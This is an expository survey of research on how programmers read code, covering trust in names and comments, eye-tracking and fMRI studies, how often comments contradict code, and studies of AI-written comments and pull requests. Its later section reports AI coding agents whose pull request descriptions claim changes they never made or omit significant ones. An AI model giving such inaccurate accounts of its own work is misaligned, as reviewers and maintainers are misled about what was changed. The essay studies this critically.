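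The programmers seldom used the written descriptions. On average they opened about 4 of the 40, mostly when they could not understand the code or needed to find which routine called another. After one programmer found a misleading description, he ignored all the others, including the accurate ones.

The programmers generally did well, although they missed some interactions between distant parts of the program. Koenemann and Robertson think the programmers would have noticed most of these immediately if they had been able to run their changes. They attribute the difference from the earlier study to program size, because systematic reading becomes impractical as programs grow. The two studies also differed in their tasks and participants, so size is only one possible explanation.

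The procedure may have reduced how much people read. The programmers said that they had worked in their normal way, but also that switching between two pieces of information was a burden. In a modern editor, opening a routine takes one click, so programmers may look at `max` more often. But the program was tiny by commercial standards, and nobody could read a fifth of a million-line program before making a small change.

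### Where programmers look

A request log records which routine a programmer opened, but not which lines she read. Eye trackers can provide some of that information. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a study of people reviewing code labelled as written by an AI model, explains the usual measures. A *fixation* is a pause of the eye on one point, in this study for more than 200 milliseconds, and a *saccade* is the quick jump between two fixations. Researchers divide the screen into *areas of interest*, such as a function's header, comments and body, and add up the fixation time in each. The study also treats the length of saccades as a sign of how thoroughly a reviewer inspects the code, presumably because long jumps suggest skimming.

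*Refactoring for Novices in Java* (2026) describes a study in which 18 developers read and summarized 63 Java methods in an ordinary programming editor. They tended to look more at a method's body than at its signature (the part of the header with its name and parameters), which suggests that they didn't usually judge a method's purpose from its name alone.

This need not contradict the experiments by Crosby and colleagues, whose participants rated the header highly, because a line can be useful without taking long to read. A reader may form a hypothesis from the name in a second and then spend several minutes testing it. The header is also often only one line. If the body has twenty, a reader who spends 10% of her time on the header still gives it about twice as much attention as an average line of the body.

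The task probably mattered too. Someone summarizing a function has a good reason to read its body, whereas the programmers who never opened `max` were working on something else. Both results would make sense if programmers read the body of the function they are asked about but rely on names for the functions it calls. They would then still leave plenty of code unchecked, but they would not be judging every function by its name.

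Beginners may get even less help from names. *Refactoring for Novices in Java* also reports an eye-tracking experiment with 32 novices that compared code written in one piece with code that had some lines moved into a separate, named method. The separate method could disrupt the novices' comprehension and increase their visual effort, even though its name could hint at what the lines did. Perhaps the novices did not trust the name enough to skip reading the method, or perhaps they had trouble following a call from one place to another.

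The developers who misunderstood `nullToEmpty` may have overlooked the type `char[]` in its header, or read it without seeing what it implied. Eye tracking could help distinguish these explanations, but researchers have only recently used it to study types. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026), an eye-tracking study of TypeScript, reports no known earlier work that used an eye tracker to assess whether type annotations are useful.

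Eye-tracking data is better evidence that people did not check something than that they did. A reviewer who approves a function without looking at its body has almost certainly not checked it, but a reviewer may also look at every line without checking it. *From Tokens to Structure* (2026) notes that researchers often combine eye-tracking data with interviews or task results because the same measure can reflect different mental states. It cites an experiment in which background styling in a code editor changed where novices looked but did not significantly change how well they understood the code.

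A missing line is especially difficult to study with eye tracking, because readers can't look at it. One reader of `remove_duplicates` might go back to `seen = set()` and scan the loop for the line that should add to the set. Another might follow the same path but notice only that the loop looks familiar. An eye tracker could record identical movements for both, so researchers could distinguish them only by their verdicts on the function.

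### Brain activity in code with and without meaningful names

Brain imaging measures effort rather than attention. For *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension* (2017), Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues scanned eight students and three professional programmers using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen as parts of the brain become more active. Before the scan, the participants studied and recalled short Java functions with meaningful names, such as `arrayAverage`.

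In the scanner, participants had up to 30 seconds to decide whether a piece of code did the same job as a function from the training. Each function came in four versions, which combined meaningful or scrambled names with normal or disrupted layout. In a separate task, meant to force line-by-line reading, participants worked out the output of code whose names did not reveal its purpose. For instance, a variable holding a reversed word was named `result` instead of `reversedWord`.

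Several language-related brain areas were significantly less active in the task with familiar functions than in the line-by-line task. Siegmund and colleagues interpret this as *neural efficiency*, meaning that people needed less mental effort when they had cues to a function's purpose. But the names in the code were not the only difference between the tasks, since people recognized functions they had studied shortly before in one and calculated the output of code in the other.

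Comparing the four versions of the familiar functions is a fairer test because the task was the same throughout. Neither scrambling the names nor disrupting the layout made a significant difference to brain activity. The study's direct comparison of code with and without beacons therefore does not support the abstract's claim that the study confirmed that beacons ease comprehension. *Neural Efficiency of Top-Down Program Comprehension* (2018), a short summary of the same research, reports finding no significant effect from beacons.

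That result is not good evidence that names are useless either. The study had only eleven participants, and Siegmund and colleagues suggest that the training may have let them recognize the functions without understanding them again. The scrambling was also incomplete. In the published example, `arrayAverage` became `ayyaoAwyyaky` and `counter` became `mgqakyy`, but the variables `array`, `sum` and `average` kept their names, so the last line, `return average`, was still a strong clue to what the function did.

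Deciding whether a familiar function works correctly is close to what a code reviewer does, so the task could have shown whether people who recognize a function still check it. But the paper reports only response times, which hardly differed, and not how often participants were right, so the lower brain activity could mean that they understood the code easily or that they recognized it and stopped thinking.

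### Mental effort on code with contradictory names

In *The Effect of Poor Source Code Lexicon and Readability*, Fakhoury, Ma and Arnaoudova (2018) measured the brain activity of 15 students as they looked for bugs in Java functions, and recorded whether they found them. Each function was 30 to 40 lines long, adapted from open source projects, and had one bug to find. Some versions contained *linguistic antipatterns*, which are recurring contradictions between a name or comment and the code. For example, a comment said that a function set a total, but the function's name began with `get`. Other versions had poor layout and structure, and some had both problems.

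The students wore a headband that shone near-infrared light through the forehead to measure oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain. An eye tracker recorded which words they were looking at, to within about three characters.

| Version of the code | Attempts | Bugs found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added problems | 11 | 10 (91%) | 3.7 minutes |
| Contradictory names and comments | 12 | 9 (75%) | 5.0 minutes |
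| Poor layout and structure | 12 | 7 (58%) | 4.7 minutes |
| Both | 10 | 4 (40%) | 6.3 minutes |

The contradictory names and comments were associated with more failures, but the difference is small. If the wording had no effect on the four failures in the first two rows, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at most one of them fell in the first row. The same calculation gives about 2% for the first and last rows, which is better evidence that the combination did harm. Both figures treat the attempts as independent, although each student made three.

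Fakhoury and colleagues found significantly higher brain activity when students read code with contradictory names and comments than when they read code without them. They report a *p*-value of 0.003 for this comparison of seven students, but with seven people their test cannot give a value below 1/128, or about 0.008. The reported value would fit eight people, so the number of students may be the only error. They also found more signs of high effort when students looked at the contradictory words than when they read ordinary code.

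Some students did compare comments with code. Two noticed that a comment described a condition the function did not implement, and both said they had searched the code for it. The same kind of check would expose the missing line in `remove_duplicates`. But these students, like the participants in the naming experiments, knew that every function contained a bug, and they made these remarks in a survey after the task.

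Six students worked on both a clean function and one that combined contradictory wording with poor layout. Two of them found the bug in the combined version, and their average brain activity was considerably higher than on the clean code. The other four missed it, and their average activity was lower than on the clean code. In the fMRI study, lower activity was taken as a sign that people understood code efficiently, but here it occurred in the students who missed the bug. They may have accepted a false interpretation and relaxed, or they may have given up, since they could end the task without finding the bug.

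The calculation leaves another possibility. To compare readings, Fakhoury and colleagues rescaled each student's readings on each function:

scaled reading = (reading − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

The lowest reading on a function becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, whatever they were originally. A student who worked hard throughout, and briefly even harder, could therefore have a lower average than one whose effort was slight but steady. So the four students' lower averages do not prove that they tried less hard on the misleading code.

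## How often names and comments contradict the code in real projects

Readers who trust names and comments are misled only when those are false, so the risk depends on how often they are false in real projects. Experiments can't measure this, because the experimenters choose how many false names and comments to put in their programs. Researchers instead study *repositories*, which store every saved version of a project's files. Programmers save their work in sets of changes called *commits*, and a researcher can compare a comment with its code before and after each one.

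Researchers can't read millions of functions themselves, so most studies use software to look for signs that a name or comment contradicts the code. What each study counts depends on which signs its software looks for.

| Sign | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The code changed but the comment didn't | Chances for a comment to go out of date | Most of these comments may still be true |
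| A programmer edited the comment along with the code | Contradictions that somebody noticed | Includes mere rewording and leaves out false comments nobody noticed |
| A name conflicts with a type or a comment | A fixed list of visible mismatches | Misses functions that have the right type but do the wrong thing |
| A language model judges the comment false | Any contradiction the model recognizes | The model makes mistakes |

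The second and third of these searches would miss the faulty `remove_duplicates`. The function returns a list, as its name suggests, and adding `seen.add(item)` to repair it makes the docstring true, so the programmer has no reason to edit the docstring. The first method would even count the repair as a chance for the docstring to go out of date.

### How often comments change with the code

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) analyzed about 3.3 million commits from 1,500 popular Java projects. It checked whether programmers who changed a method (a function that belongs to a class) also added, edited or deleted a comment in the same commit. Comments on the method changed in 7% of cases, and the comment on its class in 13%. These cases may overlap, so between 13% and 20% of code changes came with a change to either kind of comment.

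At least 80% of code changes therefore left the comments unchanged, but Wen and colleagues warn that this is not the rate at which comments contradict code. If a programmer makes a loop faster, the comment above it usually remains true, and some methods have no comment to update. Only 6% of name changes came with a change to the method's comments, which is unsurprising, since many comments never mention the name. When a developer on the Alluxio project renamed `mIn` to `mStream`, the change affected several methods, but only one of their comments mentioned the old name, and that comment stayed wrong for 20 days.

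Other comments stayed wrong for longer. The developers of Apache Cordova restructured a class in 2012 but didn't correct its comment until 2013. In bitcoinj, a wrong setting name had stopped connection timeouts from working properly. A developer corrected the name in the code but left the wrong one in a comment's example, where another programmer could have copied it.

Wen and colleagues also read 500 commits whose descriptions mentioned outdated comments or updates to comments. Of the 113 that changed a comment about what the code does, 35 corrected a wrong description and 25 updated the comment to match new behavior. The other 53, nearly half, only explained the code in more detail.

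Edits of that kind have distorted the datasets that researchers use to train detection tools. Researchers usually assume that if a programmer changed a comment along with its method, the old comment contradicted the new code. Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, checked 600 comments labeled as contradictions under this rule in one widely used dataset. Only 326 of them (54%) contradicted the code. In most of the other cases the programmer had just added or removed detail, for example by shortening "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" to "Removes the account from the database". The rule was least accurate for summaries of what a method does, which are the comments a reader is most likely to use for her first hypothesis. Only 89 of 200 summaries were real contradictions.

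The rule can also undercount inaccurate comments, because it treats any comment the programmer left alone as accurate, even if it is out of date. An edited comment may not be adequate either. *LLMCup* (Ge, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in JetBrains' Android code that used to return a set of names and now returns true or false. The developer deleted the comment's old statement about the names but did not explain what the new result meant.

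This recent work improves the labels but doesn't give a new contradiction rate for whole projects. Zhong and colleagues sampled only comments already labeled as contradictions, and the dataset's creators had discarded many of the accurate comments to balance it. None of these studies drew comments at random from current code and had experts compare each one with what the code does, which would be the direct way to estimate the rate.

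### Linguistic antipatterns

Names are easier to search for contradictions, because software can compare many of them with the type of value a function returns. *Linguistic antipatterns* (Arnaoudova, Di Penta and Antoniol, 2015) lists 17 recurring contradictions among names, comments and code, with examples from open source projects. Fakhoury and colleagues later used some of these contradictions in their brain-activity experiment.

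Sometimes a function does more than its name suggests. This one is slightly simplified:

```java
public int isValid() {
    long now = System.currentTimeMillis();
    if (now <= expires) return SourceValidity.VALID;
    expires = now + delay;
    return delegate.isValid();
}
```

A name that starts with `is` suggests that a method returns true or false, but this one returns a number with three possible values. It can also reset a timer, which few people would expect from its name.

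A function can also do less than its name suggests. Another method called `isValid` gives no answer at all:

```java
public void isValid(Object[] selection, StatusInfo res) {
    if (selection.length == 1 && selection[0] instanceof IFile)
        res.setOK();
    else
        res.setError("");
}
```

The word `void` means that the method returns nothing. It records its verdict in `res`, and the caller has to know to look there.

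In the third example, the name and the comment have opposite meanings:

```java
/** Returns true if this listener has a target for a back navigation. */
public boolean isNavigateForwardEnabled() { ... }
```

Here the name is right, since the method's body tests whether the user can go forward. Perhaps somebody copied the comment from the matching method for going back.

Arnaoudova and colleagues wrote a program to find all 17 kinds and ran it on ten open source projects, one of them in two versions. It raised 3,909 flags among 129,984 methods and 6,163 among 81,886 attributes (variables that belong to a class or object). Because one item can have several flags, it flagged at most 3.0% of the methods and 7.5% of the attributes. An earlier check found that about 72% of its flags were correct, so the true figures for these 17 kinds are probably lower, unless the program also missed many.

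The rates look very different when the comparison includes only names or comments that could contradict the code in that particular way.

| Cue | Contradiction | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Method name such as `get…` that suggests a result | Returns nothing | 88 of 17,065 (0.5%) |
| Comment on a method | Has the opposite meaning to the name or return type | 857 of 33,910 (2.5%) |
| Comment that describes a condition | The code tests no condition | 340 of 5,317 (6.4%) |
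| Method name that starts with `is` | Returns something other than true or false | 246 of 3,307 (7.4%) |
| Attribute name that suggests true or false | Holds another type of value | 836 of 1,300 (64%) |
| Method name such as `check…` or `validate…` | Neither returns a result nor raises an error | 621 of 896 (69%) |

Some flags mark code that would not mislead a reader. For example, the program flagged a method named `disable` because its return type, `ControlEnableState`, contains the word "enable". The method does disable things, and it returns a record of what was enabled before.

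Arnaoudova and colleagues tested whether programmers object to these contradictions by showing 25 pieces of code to 19 graduate students and 11 professionals who had not worked on the projects. Seventeen pieces contained an antipattern and eight did not. The participants, who had not heard of such antipatterns, rated them "poor" or "very poor" 69% of the time, while their typical rating for the other code was "good". More than 80% of participants disapproved of a `get` method that returns nothing, but only 36% disapproved of one that does extra work before returning its value.

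Fourteen developers who worked on the affected projects were more tolerant. They rated the practices as poor or very poor 51% of the time, even though the researchers had first explained what was wrong with them. They said they would change the code in 56% of cases, and they removed 5 of the 47 examples. When they knew why a contradiction existed, they most often said that the code had changed since somebody chose the name (8 cases) or that the choice was deliberate (7). In 5 cases, nobody had thought enough about the name.

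These opinions about style don't reliably identify the names that mislead people. Three of the outside developers approved of the first `isValid` method but wrongly assumed that it had two possible results instead of three.

### Whether bugs follow out-of-date comments

In *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) tested whether contradictions between comments and code are associated with bugs in eight Java projects run by the Apache Software Foundation. They used a standard algorithm to trace fixed bugs back to the commits that introduced them, then sampled equal numbers of these bug-introducing commits and other commits.

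For each sampled commit, the researchers searched every version of the project from the previous seven days for methods that differed from those in the sampled commit. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judged whether each method's current comment matched its current code. Each comparison produced one record.

| Records | From bug-introducing commits | From other commits |
|---|---|---|
| Comment contradicts the code | 5,067 | 3,313 |
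| Comment matches the code | 34,183 | 33,962 |

The *odds ratio* compares the two rows:

(5,067 / 3,313) ÷ (34,183 / 33,962) ≈ 1.52.

Of the records with a contradiction, 60% came from bug-introducing commits, compared with 50% of the other records. With a 14-day window, the odds ratio fell to 1.14, and for the earlier of the two weeks alone it was 0.95, which is no increase. Over seven days, the odds ratios for individual projects ranged from 0.72 to 2.68, and seven of the eight were above 1.

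These figures are less precise than you would expect from the number of records. Radmanesh and colleagues' target sample size requires at most about 68 bug-introducing commits from each project, so the 76,525 records may come from only about 1,100 commits. One commit can produce hundreds of records, so a few unusual commits could shift the result. The paper also gives a second set of totals for the same seven days, which works out to 1.42.

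The share of records with a contradiction is 11% in one set of totals and 6% in the other. The records cover only recently changed methods and can count the same method several times, so neither figure is a good estimate of how many comments are false. In a hand-checked test, GPT-3.5 also wrongly flagged about 5% of accurate comments, so false alarms may account for much of either figure. Random false alarms would make the link between contradictions and bugs look weaker than it is, but the link would look stronger than it is if the model is more likely to wrongly flag complicated code, which also tends to have more bugs.

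### Whether the comments cause the bugs

An outdated comment could cause a bug by misleading the next programmer who changes the code. But a programmer in a hurry may both forget to update the comment and make a mistake in the code, in which case a correct comment would not have prevented the bug.

A simpler possibility is that the contradiction and the bug are the same mistake. If somebody accidentally deletes `seen.add(item)` from a working `remove_duplicates`, the docstring matches the old code but contradicts the new code. Radmanesh and colleagues would classify the docstring as out of date and the commit as bug-introducing, even though the docstring still correctly describes what the function should do. Such cases may be common. A 2007 study by Lin Tan and colleagues reported 60 contradictions between code and comments about locks and function calls in four large projects, including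 33 in which the comment was right and the code was wrong.

The study's design can't separate these explanations, because Radmanesh and colleagues judged each comment against the code after the sampled commit. If the same commit introduced a bug and made the comment out of date, the comment was still accurate when the programmer started work, so it can't have misled her.

They infer from the weaker result for the earlier week that the effect of a contradiction fades with time. But a comment stays false until somebody corrects it, so if false comments cause bugs by misleading people, it is hard to see why they would stop after a week. A brief spell of hurried work would explain the pattern better. However, the two weeks overlap in the data, because the difference between a ten-day-old version and the current one includes everything that changed in the last seven days.

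An older study, *On the Relationship between Comment Update Practices and Software Bugs* (Ibrahim, Bettenburg and colleagues, 2012), also gives some reason to doubt that misleading comments are the whole explanation. It found a strong relation between how programmers update comments and later bugs in FreeBSD, PostgreSQL and Eclipse. Bugs were more likely after a commit that changed only a function's code when programmers had always updated its comment too. They were also more likely after a sudden update to a comment that programmers usually left alone. A neglected comment can't explain the second case, so any unusual change to a function may be risky, whatever happens to its comment.

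Radmanesh and colleagues report that Tan's group found two out-of-date comments in Mozilla that had led to a new bug in later versions. Such cases are better evidence than an odds ratio that out-of-date comments cause bugs, but two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by having programmers change code with true, false or missing comments and counting the bugs they introduce. If the programmers were assigned to the three groups at random, hurry would affect each group about equally. Fakhoury and colleagues ran a fairly similar experiment, but their students looked for existing bugs instead of writing new code. In a working project, researchers could find several hundred false comments, correct half of them at random, and compare how many bugs later appear in the two sets of functions.

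Without running an experiment, researchers could limit their count to bugs that a different programmer introduced in a later commit, and compare each function's bug record before and after its comment went out of date. None of the repository studies described here used any of these designs, and no one seems to have published a trial in which researchers corrected a random selection of comments.

### Why the rate matters

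Suppose that a share *r* of names and comments are false, that checking one costs *c*, that a check exposes a false one with probability *d*, and that relying on a false one costs *H*. Checking is worthwhile on average if

*r* × *d* × *H* > *c*.

When 3% of names are false, a five-minute check that exposes four out of five of them (invented figures) saves time on average only if a mistake would waste more than about three and a half hours. When 0.3% are false, the mistake would have to waste almost 35 hours. It is therefore rational to trust names in a project where they are nearly always right, but a reader who does so will still accept nearly every false name she meets.

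False names are probably also harder to notice when they are rare, because a programmer who has read hundreds of accurate names has no particular reason to doubt the next one. This is an inference, since none of the experiments on code described so far varied how many of the names were false. An experimenter could test it by showing two groups the same misleading name, after one group had read twenty accurate names and the other had read a mixture of accurate and false ones. The inference is consistent with the behavior of a programmer in Koenemann and Robertson's study, who gave up on the written descriptions after a single one misled him.

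Programmers need to know how often the particular kind of name or comment they are reading is wrong. In the projects that Arnaoudova and colleagues studied, methods with names like `getTotal` almost always returned something, so checking that they did would have wasted time. But more than half of the methods with names like `checkTotal` had no way to report a problem, because they neither returned a result nor raised an error.

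## Comments and descriptions written by AI models, and how people judge them

AI models now write a lot of code. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, released in 2025, opened more than 400,000 pull requests on the hosting site GitHub within two months, according to a figure cited in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). A pull request is a proposed code change, submitted with a description for review. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% of developers used AI tools or planned to, according to *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). Neither figure measures the share of all code that models write.

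An AI agent writes the names and comments in its code and the description that a reviewer reads first, so the reviewer may have only the agent's account of the change.

### Whether the comment comes before or after the code

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and chooses each one on the basis of the text so far. If *q* is the request, *d* the docstring and *b* the body of the function that follows it, the probability that the model writes this pair is

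*p*(*d*, *b* | *q*) = *p*(*d* | *q*) × *p*(*b* | *q*, *d*).

The model writes the docstring before any of the body exists, so the docstring can't be a report on the body. It is evidence of what the user asked for, or at least of how the model interpreted the request. The body depends on both the request and the docstring, but it may still do something else. Gao and colleagues reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs, where code runs but does the wrong thing, are among the kinds that researchers report most often in AI-generated code.

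Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the last *n* items of a list, and the model writes this:

```python
def last_items(items, n):
    """Return the last n items of the list."""
    return items[-n:]
```

The expression `items[-n:]` takes everything from the *n*th-to-last item onward, so it works when `n` is 1 or 2. When `n` is 0, the function should return an empty list, but Python treats −0 as 0, so it starts at the beginning and returns the whole list. A careful reader can find this bug by comparing the docstring with the code.

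Suppose somebody deletes the docstring and asks a model to write a new one for the finished function. The model might write "Return the last n items, or the whole list if n is 0." This is true, but it presents the bug as intended behavior. A reviewer who compares the docstring with the code will find that they agree, and so would software that checks comments against code. The reviewer could detect the bug only if she knew what the user originally wanted. The same docstring could also mislead another AI model that reads the function later.

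This account of the two orders is partly an inference from how models generate text. No study appears to have compared comments that a model wrote before faulty code with comments it wrote afterwards. The distinction is also less clear in practice, because some models draft a solution before they write their answer, and an agent can run its code and then edit both the code and the docstring.

Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Talking to Itself While Coding*, tested how comments affect the code that follows them. They took blocks of comments from strong models' solutions to programming problems and placed them at the start of four weaker models' answers. When the comments came from a solution that passed its tests, the share of problems the weaker models solved rose by 17.2 percentage points on average. Comments written for a different problem lowered that share by 20.8 points.

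Pan and colleagues also altered correct comments in one place, replacing either the name of the method or one key step. One weaker model, Qwen3-8B, solved 54% of the problems without comments, 71% with the correct comments and 48% with the altered ones. The other three also lost the benefit. A single mistake in a comment can therefore cancel the help the rest would have given. The mistake may also carry over into the code, so that the comment and the code agree but are both wrong. The experiment does not show how often that happened, because they checked whether each program passed its tests, not whether it did what the comment described.

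A reader also cannot judge a solution by how many comments it has. Comments made up 71.4% of the output of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1% of the output of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B, yet both solved about 81% of the problems. For most of the 88 models compared, the amount of commenting in a solution was also only weakly related to whether it passed.

### How often model-written comments are false

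The solutions in the same study came from 13 models. Pan and colleagues used another model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, to sort each comment line by intent into one of seven classes, such as explaining a choice, naming a method or describing a step. The "misleading" class was for comments that are factually incorrect about the code beside them.

| Model | Problems solved | Comment lines classed as misleading |
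|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 72.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 69.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 59.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 55.9% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 51.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45.3% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-Small-2603 | 44.2% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 38.5% | 0.1% |
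| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 25.2% | 0.2% |

These figures put the share of false model-written comments near zero, which may be too low. The judge found almost nothing wrong with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's comments, even though about three quarters of its programs failed. Part of the explanation is that a comment such as "sort the array" can be true of a program that gives the wrong answer. According to the judge, about three quarters of this model's comment lines described single steps or details of that kind.

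The judge may also have missed false comments. It received the code without the problem or the test results. Nobody can assess a comment such as "this order gives the lowest total cost" without knowing which costs the program is supposed to minimize, and probably working through some examples. The judge was also likely to overlook missing lines. To reject the comment "skip items we have already seen" in `remove_duplicates`, it would have to notice that the code never adds anything to `seen`. A model that has learned the usual pattern might overlook this just as a person might, although Pan and colleagues did not test it.

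Pan and colleagues checked the judge's accuracy against 100 pieces of code that one of the researchers labeled by hand, but the misleading class had only two cases, too few to measure agreement. The judge was also one of the 13 models, and it gave its own comments a score of 0.0%. Six other models received the same score, so there is no sign that it favored itself, but a model may well be poor at noticing the kinds of mistake it makes. Pan and colleagues draw no conclusions from the misleading class. They merged it into an "other" category, which they left out of their quantitative findings because the labels were unreliable.

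If programs have 15 comment lines each and 0.7% of those lines are false, as many as one program in ten could contain a false comment.

Pan and colleagues cite an earlier study with less favorable results, *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution* (Kang, Milliken and Yoo, 2024), as evidence that model-written comments are often inaccurate. Kang's group had a model turn comments into tests and ran the tests on the code. Code failed more of these tests when the comment misdescribed its behavior. Some of the comments came from StarCoder, an older model, so newer models may write more accurate ones. But the two studies also detected errors differently, and running the code can expose mistakes that a judge would miss by reading it.

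### Descriptions that do not match the change

An agent's pull request description covers a whole change, which may involve many files. A mismatch between the description and the change is called a message–code inconsistency. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) looked for these mismatches in 23,247 pull requests by five agents, all submitted to GitHub projects with more than 100 stars.

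They gave each pull request a score from 0 to 1:

*s* = 0.3 *s_s* + 0.4 *s_f* + 0.3 *s_t*.

Here *s_s* measures whether the length of the description suits the amount of changed code. *s_f* measures whether the change includes the types of file that the description mentions, so a description that mentions tests loses points if no test file changed. *s_t* measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. Gong and colleagues flagged the 406 pull requests (1.7%) that scored below 0.61.

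This measures fairly obvious mismatches. An agent could submit the faulty `remove_duplicates` with the description "Add a function that removes duplicates and preserves order" and get a good score, because the score doesn't depend on what the function does.

The score is also imperfect at finding obvious mismatches. Two of the researchers classified 600 of the pull requests by hand. About 74% of those the score flagged were mismatched, but it flagged only 55% of the mismatched ones. If the same rates held for all the pull requests, the true share of mismatches would be 1.7% × 0.74 / 0.55, or about 2.3%. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover a range of scores. They also did not apply the score to pull requests by people, so neither the 1.7% nor the 2.3% shows whether agents describe their changes less accurately than people do.

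Gong and colleagues classified the problems in 432 descriptions that matched the change only partly or not at all. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes it had not made. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained only generic or unfinished text.

The most common type of error is the one we would expect if an agent bases its description on the request. For example, an agent asked to add a feature and tests for it might write only the feature and then describe both. But an agent can read its own changes before it describes them, so this type of error doesn't prove that it worked from the request. Some of the descriptions may also have been plans for unfinished work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that a pull request contains changes, and to look out for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it".

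Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others, but this difference varies greatly among the agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Accepted if flagged | Accepted if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% | 87.2% |
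| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 45.5% | 58.3% |

More than half of the flagged pull requests came from Copilot, and maintainers accepted only 8 of those 234. They accepted 62% of the flagged pull requests from other agents. If they had accepted each agent's flagged pull requests at the same rate as its unflagged ones, that figure would have been about 83%. The gap outside Copilot is therefore about 20 points, which is substantial but much smaller than the headline figure.

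Gong and colleagues found that the association remained after they controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. They acknowledge that this doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections. Maintainers may reject a change because it is unfinished, whatever its description, and an agent that misunderstood a task may write both bad code and a bad description. The rejections also don't prove that reviewers are good at spotting false descriptions. A reviewer can easily see that a pull request is empty, but the score was not designed to identify changes that look complete but do the wrong thing.

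### Whether comments make people accept model-written code

Some programmers think that neat AI code makes reviewers careless. Agarwal and colleagues used language models to help sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and online discussions about code review, and built a theory from them. One of its claims is that reviewers check code less thoroughly when it looks clean and conventional, and so catch fewer bugs. One writer in their sample warned that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Others wrote that they are especially suspicious of AI code and so check it more closely. These are opinions, some possibly written by AI models, and Agarwal and colleagues present their theory as a set of claims to test.

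In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' pull requests that GitHub projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, this share had fallen to roughly the rate for human pull requests, about 14%, so the figures do not show a steady decline in checking. But a developer who assigns a task to an agent and then reviews the result may count either as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal and colleagues found that this choice determines whether agents' pull requests get more or less independent review than human ones.

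In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) ran a controlled experiment on whether comments affect how much AI code people use. Their analysis covered 173 programmers, who first spent up to ten minutes trying to solve a JavaScript problem alone. Each then received a solution written by ChatGPT, either with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. Li and colleagues measured how closely the programmers' final code resembled the AI's, ignoring the comments. Programmers who saw comments used more of the AI's code, regardless of their expertise.

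This experiment is evidence that comments can influence what people do with code, whereas many earlier experiments measured only understanding or opinion. But every solution in it was correct, so using more of the code was sensible. Perhaps the comments helped people understand good code, or made them less inclined to check it. Only an experiment with faulty solutions could show which. ChatGPT also wrote the two versions of the code from different instructions, so they may have differed in more than their comments. Pan and colleagues found that an instruction about comments can change the quality of the code. When they told one small model, Gemma-4-E4B, to write no comments, the share of problems it solved fell by 14.5 percentage points.

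### Programmers judging model-written assertions

An *assertion* is a line of code that checks a condition and stops the program with an error if it is false. Some researchers suggest that people could check AI-written code by reading assertions about its results instead of the code itself. This works only if people can tell a correct assertion from an incorrect one.

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each saw ten short functions with docstrings and was told to assume the functions were correct. Each function came with an assertion written by an OpenAI model, and the programmers decided whether it accurately described what the function returned.

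Participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds of assertion, and it was no higher when their judgments were right than when they were wrong.

The largest difference was for a function called `common`, which returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. This was the incorrect assertion, where `ret` is the function's result:

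```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

If `l1` is `[1, 1, 2]` and `l2` is `[1, 4]`, the function correctly returns `[1]`. But the assertion goes through `l1`, finds the value 1 twice and compares `[1]` with `[1, 1]`, so it wrongly stops the program. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognized that it was incorrect, while 92% recognized the correct one. The condition `ret.count(value) == 1` may have acted as a beacon, because it looks like the test for repeats that a reader expects, but it doesn't remove the repeats that come from `l1`.

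A reviewer's approval was weak evidence that an assertion was correct. The programmers approved 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so an approval multiplies the odds that an assertion is correct by 0.74 / 0.51, or about 1.45. If nine in ten assertions were correct (an invented figure), an approval would raise the odds from 9 to 1 to about 13 to 1, and the probability from 90% to 93%.

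Programmers who accepted an incorrect assertion took 97 seconds on average, and those who rejected one took 123 seconds. This fits the idea that people stop checking once an assertion seems right, but those who rejected one may have taken longer because they had already noticed a problem.

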